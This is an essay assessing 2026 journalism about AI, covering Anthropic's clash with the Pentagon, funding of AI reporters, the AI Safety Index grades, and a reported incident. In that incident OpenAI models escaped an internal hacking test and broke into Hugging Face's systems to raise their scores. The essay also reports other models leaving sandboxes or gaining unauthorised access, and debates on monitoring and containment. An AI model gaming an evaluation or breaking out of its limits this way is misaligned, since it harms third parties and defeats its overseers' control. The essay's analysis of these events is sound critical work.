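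On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela, reportedly with Claude's help. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that an Anthropic executive afterwards called Palantir, a company that analyses data for the government, to express concern about the raid and ask whether the military had used Claude. Anthropic disputed this. A former Trump official who is close to the company said that a Palantir employee had raised the subject on a routine call, and that Anthropic's questions did not suggest disapproval.

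Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. By the end of the talks, Anthropic's executives believed they were close to a compromise. The remaining disagreement was over whether the Pentagon could use Claude to analyse bulk data on Americans that it had bought commercially. Michael asked to speak to Amodei, who was unavailable. Minutes later the deadline passed and Hegseth declared the talks over. President Trump had already ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon that evening.

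The administration also said it would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which TIME described as the first known use of the label against an American company. SecurityWeek reported that the rule behind the label is meant to stop foreign adversaries from harming national security systems. Hegseth had threatened to bar anyone who did business with the government from dealing with Anthropic. The formal letter of 4 March was narrower, and Anthropic read it as applying only to military contracts. The company sued on 9 March.

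Booth and Perrigo had also seen a second letter, to Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee. It showed that the Pentagon had invoked another statute, which could let other agencies exclude Anthropic from their contracts and supply chains. This is the most valuable original reporting in the profile, because it qualifies Anthropic's reassurance that the damage was limited.

Other parts of the account are less well supported. The day before the deadline, the Pentagon offered new wording that seemed to accept Anthropic's limits. An unnamed person familiar with the talks said it contained loopholes, but Booth and Perrigo do not quote the wording or give the Pentagon's response.

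### The Pentagon's side

TIME published a full transcript of its interview with Michael the same day as the profile, under the headline *The Pentagon's Side of the Anthropic Battle*. This was good practice, since Michael had led the negotiations and readers could see for themselves what he had said.

The profile quotes three of Michael's arguments. He said that he could not run a department of three million people "on exceptions that I can't imagine or fathom". The call to Palantir made him worry that Anthropic might shut off its model during an operation and put lives at risk. He also denied that politics had played any part. Amodei had written in a leaked memo that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise". Michael called that claim a "total fabrication".

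Booth and Perrigo summarised the Pentagon's complaint about "unnecessary guardrails" but hardly explained why it thought them unnecessary. Michael argued in an interview with the technology publication Pirate Wires that the department's bureaucracy and bodies such as the Federal Aviation Administration already imposed plenty of restrictions and safety tests. This is a better argument than any of the three in the profile, because it addresses whether Anthropic's limits were needed. It is stronger for weapons, which the military tests, than for surveillance, where Anthropic complained of a gap in the law itself. The profile also omits Michael's accusation that Anthropic leaked the negotiations to attract OpenAI's researchers and anti-Trump customers.

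Michael's simplest argument, quoted in Fortune (2026), was that a company cannot sell AI to the Department of War and then refuse to "let it do Department of War things". *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that he also described a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised how indispensable Anthropic had become. The profile conveys some of this through a former defence official, who said the military regarded Claude as the best model available.

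According to SecurityWeek, Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out of classified systems, including some in use in the war with Iran. The profile leaves this out, which makes the break seem more sudden than it was. The delay is somewhat at odds with Michael's claim that Anthropic's attitude endangered soldiers, though it is what one would expect of a department that had come to depend on Claude.

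Michael's denial of a political motive is hard to accept in Trump's case. Booth and Perrigo quote the president's post calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", but they do so several pages after the denial and don't compare the two. OpenAI's contract might settle how much the disputed terms mattered. If the Pentagon gave OpenAI the same limits it had refused Anthropic, the terms can't have been the whole problem. OpenAI said it had secured those limits, but lawyers told TIME that nobody could confirm this without seeing the full contract.

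### Breaker's criticism

That week Breaker, a newsletter about the media business, ran an item headed "About Time for A Disclosure". It described the profile as championing Anthropic while drawing attention to OpenAI's links with the Trump administration. It also reported that the article left out "an important detail" about Booth's career before TIME. The detail itself is behind the newsletter's paywall.

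The charge of flattery is partly fair. Breaker quoted an excited passage on Anthropic's commercial success that includes the sentence "Its revenues are a rocket ship". Elsewhere Booth and Perrigo describe Anthropic, without citing a source, as the company "with the greatest emphasis on safety". That may be true, but it is a flattering judgement, and no company had earned an A when TIME reported on the AI Safety Index in July. Booth and Perrigo also call the administration "hostile, favor-trading" in their own voice.

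But Breaker's summary leaves out most of the profile's unflattering material about Anthropic, such as the abandoned promise and Hubinger's experiments. Deep Ganguli, who leads the company's research on AI's effects on society, told TIME that Anthropic "might be speaking out of both sides of our mouths" when it warns about job losses while selling tools that could cause them. Booth and Perrigo also reported that Anthropic's detractors thought it had shown "an essential hubris" by bringing powerful technology into government and expecting to control its use. Breaker quoted Amodei's memo at length but omitted Michael's denial, which immediately follows it in the profile.

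The profile's only financial disclosure is a parenthetical note that Salesforce, whose chief executive, Marc Benioff, owns TIME, is an investor in Anthropic. It does not mention that Benioff also had a stake in one of Anthropic's rivals. A profile of SpaceX in the same print issue identifies him as an investor and reports that SpaceX was merging with xAI, which had just signed its own agreement with the Pentagon. Benioff therefore had financial interests on both sides of the story, which makes a simple bias towards Anthropic less likely, but the Anthropic profile disclosed only one of them.

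TIME later made a similar arrangement with OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Its August 2026 cover story on OpenAI drew on "unprecedented access inside the company", in the words of a staff memo that TIME (2026) made public. This suggests that the magazine seeks access to whichever company is in the news. The drawback is that a reporter who spends days with any company's staff will tend to tell the story in their terms.

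### Who pays for AI reporters

Breaker's item appeared during a wider argument about the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays for reporters to work in other organisations' newsrooms. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page, fellows train for three months, then spend nine months at a news organisation and may stay another year. Salaries start at $75,000 and reach $135,000 for senior fellows. TIME had taken four fellows by December 2025, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), published by the news site Semafor.

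Tani did not name the four. One was Tharin Pillay, Booth's co-author on the November 2024 article about Trump's election, since TIME's *Tharin Pillay* page states that the Tarbell Fellowship supports him. Booth's TIME page mentions no fellowship, but he may still have held one, because a short current biography need not list former funding. Breaker may also have had something other than a fellowship in mind, since Tarbell's fellows at TIME work there as reporters and Breaker was writing about what Booth did before he joined. Booth wrote in *My first piece in TIME* that an essay by the blogger Tim Urban had got him interested in AI in 2015.

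Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in total funding for Tarbell since 2022. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave 89% of this. The foundation has ties to Anthropic and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money available and counts AI among the greatest dangers. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and publishes the AI Safety Index, gave about 1%.

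That 1% led to the dispute. In autumn 2025, a Tarbell fellow at NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to nonprofits that had criticised it. The Future of Life Institute was one of the groups in the story. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, and NBC added a disclosure. According to Tani, OpenAI was frustrated by the funding, not the reporting.

The Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, made the critics' case in the most detail in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. It reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent subjects. It argued that the funding amplified the donors' concerns, noting that NBC had taken on its fellow a month before making large layoffs. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

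Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, replied that Tarbell kept "a strict firewall" between its funding and what fellows write, and never directed assignments or angles. He thought it telling that OpenAI had attacked the reporting without answering its findings. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director and a former executive editor of TIME, said the foundation had "no involvement in coverage decisions". She described as common sense its view that AI has great potential but could pose unprecedented risks.

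The Examiner's review is weak evidence of influence. The Examiner did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters, who also often write about safety and regulation. It also counted subjects such as deepfakes and the energy use of data centres, which worry many people outside effective altruism. Some of the fellows' stories were favourable to AI. Tani, who had doubts about the arrangement, credited fellows with scoops, including critical stories about both Anthropic and OpenAI.

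The replies don't address the more important concern, which is that a donor can influence coverage without directing any story if its money determines how many reporters cover AI and who trains them before they start. Tani advised editors to think twice before taking in journalists paid by an outside group with a point of view, at a time when public trust in the media was already low. Semafor itself had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow, but ended the agreement within weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

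Disclosure seems a sufficient and easy remedy for most stories. NBC only needed to add a note, and TIME provides the information in Pillay's biography. Disclosure will matter more as the funding grows. Tani (2026) reports in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that Tarbell planned to announce a fund for newsrooms and other reporting projects in October 2026, and a pledge to spend $10 million on AI coverage by the end of 2027.

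The profile gives little support to the idea that Booth was hiding such connections. He and Perrigo discuss at length Anthropic's "deep roots" in effective altruism, including Daniela Amodei's marriage to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and works on safety policy at Anthropic. They also quote David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who accused the company of frightening governments into rules that would protect it from start-ups.

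### The backlash to Anthropic's advertisement

Booth wrote about Anthropic again on 17 July 2026, in *The Backlash to Anthropic's Ad Misses Something Bigger*. In the summary beneath the headline, the campaign "struck many as tone-deaf" but was "more candid than most AI marketing". The headline and summary take a side more openly than most of the headlines on Booth's earlier safety stories, and that side is closer to Anthropic's, though editors often write these lines.

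The cover story also credits Anthropic with frankness. Its most memorable quotations are from employees describing the dangers of their own work. Dave Orr, the head of safeguards, compared the work to driving along a cliff road at 75 miles an hour instead of 25. Kaplan was also candid about why Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. Such candour is useful to reporters and the public, and other companies offer less of it, but it does not make a company's models safer.

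## Safety grades and the Hugging Face incident, July 2026 onward

On 7 July 2026, ten days before Booth's story on Anthropic's advertisement, TIME published his article *The Latest AI Safety Rankings Are In. Nobody Gets an A*. It covered the summer edition of the AI Safety Index, a report card in which outside experts grade AI companies' conduct on safety.

### How the experts graded

Seven experts volunteered to grade nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They included Stuart Russell, who had criticised the Paris programme in Booth's 2025 story, and Yi Zeng, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. They considered 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Most of the evidence was public, such as research papers, company policies and news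 reports, and the institute added companies' answers to a survey. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The experts gave each company a letter grade in each domain, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

An A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2. The table shows the 2026 results beside the scores from the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 *AI Safety Index*.

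| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Score, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.64 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 1.76 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D- | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | not graded |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.23 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not graded |

Of the seven companies graded in both summers, all but xAI scored higher in 2026. But since the December 2025 edition, four companies' grades had fallen and only Meta's had risen. Companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of much more capable AI. The Future of Life Institute wrote that no company exceeded a C- in that domain, but the highest mark in its table is a D+.

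The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Some had made the promise depend on what competitors did. Booth's cover story had already reported Anthropic's change, which the index urged the company to reverse. The index also criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", despite the limits the company had defended against the Pentagon.

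"Nobody Gets an A" emphasizes how far the best companies fall short of a fixed standard. That is accurate but was not new, because no company had earned an A in any earlier edition. TIME had reported on the first index, in which Anthropic ranked highest with a C. Other outlets led with the broken promises. Iowa Public Radio's headline, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), was more informative, and readers can check its finding without relying on anyone's grades by comparing a company's old policy with its new one.

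### Objections to the grades

The grades are easier to dispute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The institute keeps reviewers' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of Bs and Ds. It also gives scores to two decimal places, which suggests more precision than a process like this can have.

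Companies also lose marks for withholding information. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and they took the bottom four places. Careless companies may be less likely to fill in questionnaires, but ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a secretive company would score badly even if its precautions were good.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls and whose workings outsiders can scrutinise. This is a reasonable complaint about some of the indicators, but it does not explain the index's first recommendation to Mistral, which was to publish a full safety framework. The company had promised in Seoul to publish one before the Paris summit.

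The index is also limited because it mostly grades what companies write and disclose, and a company with good policies can still release a model that behaves badly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched in December, tests the models themselves. It measures how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and whether the refusals hold when a user tries common tricks. But a refusal test would have given little warning of what OpenAI's models did in July, because nobody had asked them to attack another company.

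The Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, with a C+, but advised it to evaluate the risks of using a model internally before widespread use within the company.

### The Hugging Face incident

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not released, had escaped from an internal test of their hacking skills. They broke into Hugging Face's systems to get information that would raise their scores. This was specification gaming, as in the chess study, but the victim was a real company. Hugging Face had announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose models were behind it.

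Three days later, TIME published *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), which its archive lists as *What We Should Learn From AI's 'Warning Shot'*. Fortune (2026) had already used the phrase "warning shot" on 22 July, and Booth credited it to "many". He added the question of what heeding the warning would involve.

Booth's story contains evidence of earlier, similar incidents, although he reported that observers considered the July attack the first real-world case of loss of control. The attack differed from the earlier incidents in harming an outside company. An anonymous OpenAI employee told him that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. The day before it disclosed the attack, OpenAI revealed that it had shut down another model after it left its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to hold it. In April, Anthropic had disclosed that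 its Mythos model had gained unauthorised access during internal use. A researcher who was having lunch in a park found out by getting an email from the model. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, wrote in Fortune (2026) that developers had long expected something like the July attack.

Experts also disagreed about the word "rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, said in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* that the system "was asked to do something, and it did it". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, thought the word fitted because the behaviour was so far from what OpenAI wanted, even if the models had developed no malicious aims. Booth avoided the word, and "loss of control" is the better term because it does not imply a motive.

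Booth wrote that the immediate consequences were limited, which matched what OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed. By the end of July, the companies had also disclosed that the attack was more extensive than first thought and had reached several third-party accounts and services.

### What the law required OpenAI to report

The first of Booth's four remedies is compulsory disclosure. When he wrote, the public did not know how long the models had been running, whether they had worked together or what instructions they had received. OpenAI had promised to share more after an investigation, and Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that a technical report was due in the "coming weeks", but these disclosures were voluntary.

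California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents. According to Booth, an incident counts only if it risks killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or destroying more than $1 billion of property. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. Nobody was hurt, and the disclosed damage was far below $1 billion. By the threshold Booth describes, OpenAI could legally have chosen not to disclose that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

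The word "risks" leaves some room for argument. Booth noted that the same behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse, and a regulator might say that a model able to do this to Hugging Face could do it elsewhere. But the company is the first to judge whether an incident is serious enough to report, and it has a strong incentive to decide that it is not.

Mackenzie Arnold, director of US policy at the think tank LawAI, told Booth the bar is so high that "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported". Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, wrote on X that the version the legislature passed would have covered the incident. He blamed the change on lobbying by OpenAI, Bloomberg and the investment firm a16z. "The law shouldn't give them a choice," he wrote. Jacob Hilton had earlier told Booth that SB 53's whistleblower rules would miss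 harms below the threshold, and the July incident is that kind of harm.

Nobody in the story defends the threshold. The usual argument for having one is that regulators who receive reports of every minor failure may miss the important ones. That would not justify excluding a break-in at another company, but neither Arnold nor Bores says in the story where to draw the line. The story also includes no reply from any of the three organisations that Bores accused of lobbying. OpenAI did not respond to Booth's request for comment.

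### Containment and monitoring

Booth's sources disagreed about how much it would help to strengthen containment. The OpenAI employee said the company always tried to fix the weaknesses that models found, but that it was "impossible to patch every single thing that a creative AI can do". Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, a nonprofit, wanted stronger containment but thought people should prepare for a world in which even the best practices fall short.

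Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor at OpenAI, disputed that OpenAI had reached that point. She told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that this one had never been fully sealed off. Khlaaf used to audit safety in nuclear plants, which often disconnect critical systems from the internet. Her argument fits the evidence better. The incident isn't evidence that good containment fails against today's models, because OpenAI had not used the strictest kind. Wildeford is worried about later models, so both could be right.

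There was little disagreement about live monitoring. The OpenAI employee in Booth's reporting said that the company carefully watched agents working on its Codex coding platform, but ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. Hugging Face said the attack lasted a weekend, which suggested that nobody at OpenAI had noticed for some time. Zack Korman, chief executive of Embroidery, a start-up that oversees AI agents, called it "irresponsible" to run a cybersecurity test without close supervision. Korman sells such supervision, but independent researchers agreed. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Scientific American he was surprised that OpenAI had only just begun to assess an agent's whole sequence of actions, instead of judging each step alone.

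In a statement that Booth quoted, OpenAI acknowledged that the incident showed a need for stronger monitoring during internal testing and for better alignment and cyber protections. Korman told Booth that live monitoring of agents was already common, even outside the top AI companies, which makes it the easiest of the four remedies to demand.

Booth had written that the problem was not unique to OpenAI and that this was unlikely to be the last such incident. More evidence of weak containment came days later, about a week after OpenAI's disclosure, when Anthropic announced that its own models had left a test environment and entered real computer systems. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies had paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails.

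He had also stated that no laws governed the security of models that companies use internally. That may be too simple for the EU, whose AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to keep them secure but exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. It is unclear whether the security requirement covers a test like OpenAI's, in which one model was already public and the other was unreleased.

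### Safer development

The fourth remedy combines two rather different ideas. One is alignment, the effort to build models that behave as intended without guardrails. OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity guardrails for the test to measure the models' full abilities, so only the models' training could have prevented the attack. The OpenAI employee said that the company trained models to do "whatever it takes" to finish a task and was "nowhere near" knowing how to rule out dangerous methods.

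Khlaaf suggested that companies put more effort into skills that mainly help defenders, such as detecting attacks and repairing software, and less into building attacks. This would not make models more obedient, but it might better protect potential victims. *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, published on Schneier on Security, adds a difficulty that Booth's story does not mention. Hugging Face could not use the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic to analyse the attack because both companies restricted their use for cybersecurity. Better defensive skills would do little for victims who are denied access in the same way.

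The same essay calls attempts to control AI, such as export controls, kill switches and a pause in research, futile because most rules apply in one country and don't affect models that people run on their own machines. This is a weaker objection to Booth's remedies, because a company can seal off and supervise its own tests whatever happens abroad.

OpenAI had said that its new controls were slowing its research. The story ends with Hobbhahn, who thought the slowdown was worth it. "This is humanity's last technology," he said. "We cannot screw this up."

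### A warning that can also advertise

Five days after Booth's story, the law professor Kate Klonick argued on the legal site Lawfare that this way of talking suits the companies. Her article, *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), drew on the historian Lee Vinsel's idea of "criti-hype", criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so helps to market its products. She wrote that OpenAI had described models so capable and determined that they fought their way out, when it could have described a company that lowered its safeguards and set up its test badly. She did not think OpenAI had staged the attack, but she worried that lawmakers who accept the story of an unstoppable machine will choose the wrong remedy. The day after the disclosure, two members of Congress had proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down.

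Some of Booth's language is open to this criticism. He wrote of "mischievous agents" that "get up to no good", and he gave Hobbhahn the last word. The employee's remark about a "creative AI" that nobody can fully contain is a confession that also praises the AI.

Klonick wanted compulsory incident reports, security standards for internal tests, independent audits, and liability for companies that harm others. Booth's story argues for the first two, quotes Khlaaf at length on ordinary engineering failures, and does not propose a kill switch. It leaves out audits and liability. Omitting liability is more surprising, because the story is about a company whose product broke into someone else's computers. The story also has no interview with Hugging Face, whose views on compensation would have been worth hearing.

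Klonick's either-or is also too sharp. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's test was of a normal kind but the models had become more powerful. If he is right, carelessness that did little harm in earlier years had become dangerous because the models were more capable, and a reporter has to convey both the carelessness and the increase in capability.

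### Jacob Coxon, and two communities at odds

Booth returned to the incident in September in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He interviewed Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had resigned from Anthropic the day before. Coxon's post accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" drew more than 90 million views within 24 hours.

Booth's story explains well why Coxon's resignation was unusual. Most of the prominent researchers who had left with public warnings had worked on safety, whereas Coxon had spent about three years helping to make models more capable. Coxon told Booth that no single discovery had prompted the decision. One reason was the speed of progress, especially in mathematics, where OpenAI had announced that roughly 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. Another was the Hugging Face attack, which made it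 seem plausible that AI could escape human control. At a minimum, Coxon wanted the leading companies to agree not to speed up recursive self-improvement.

The interview is evidence of what one insider, Coxon, believed. Coxon said colleagues accepted that the race would continue and tried to do their own work safely. The interview adds no new facts about the models. Booth corroborated part of it with a public post by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10%. Coxon is the only source for the claim that many more people at OpenAI were there "just for money", and neither company responded in time.

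The only critic Booth quoted was the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who called the post "sanctimonious doomer posting". Coxon replied that the companies' own chief executives had signed a statement in 2023 about the risk of extinction. That answers the insult but not the more serious objection Ball raised in Prospect magazine, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that the industry itself imposed the story of AI destroying humanity. A critic who believes this would see the chief executives' statement as part of the problem. Coxon is harder to dismiss on those grounds than the chief executives, having just given up a job in the industry.

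Booth's former co-author, Perrigo (2026), wrote TIME's 15 September cover story on the wider alarm, *The AI Tipping Point*. Booth next turned to the argument that had run through the reaction to the July attack, between people who saw a machine beyond control and people who saw a badly secured test. *AI Safety and Cybersecurity Should Be Allies. Instead, They're at Odds* (Booth, 2026), published on 20 October, describes how the two communities were clashing over ways to control AI and over "who gets to decide whether it's safe".
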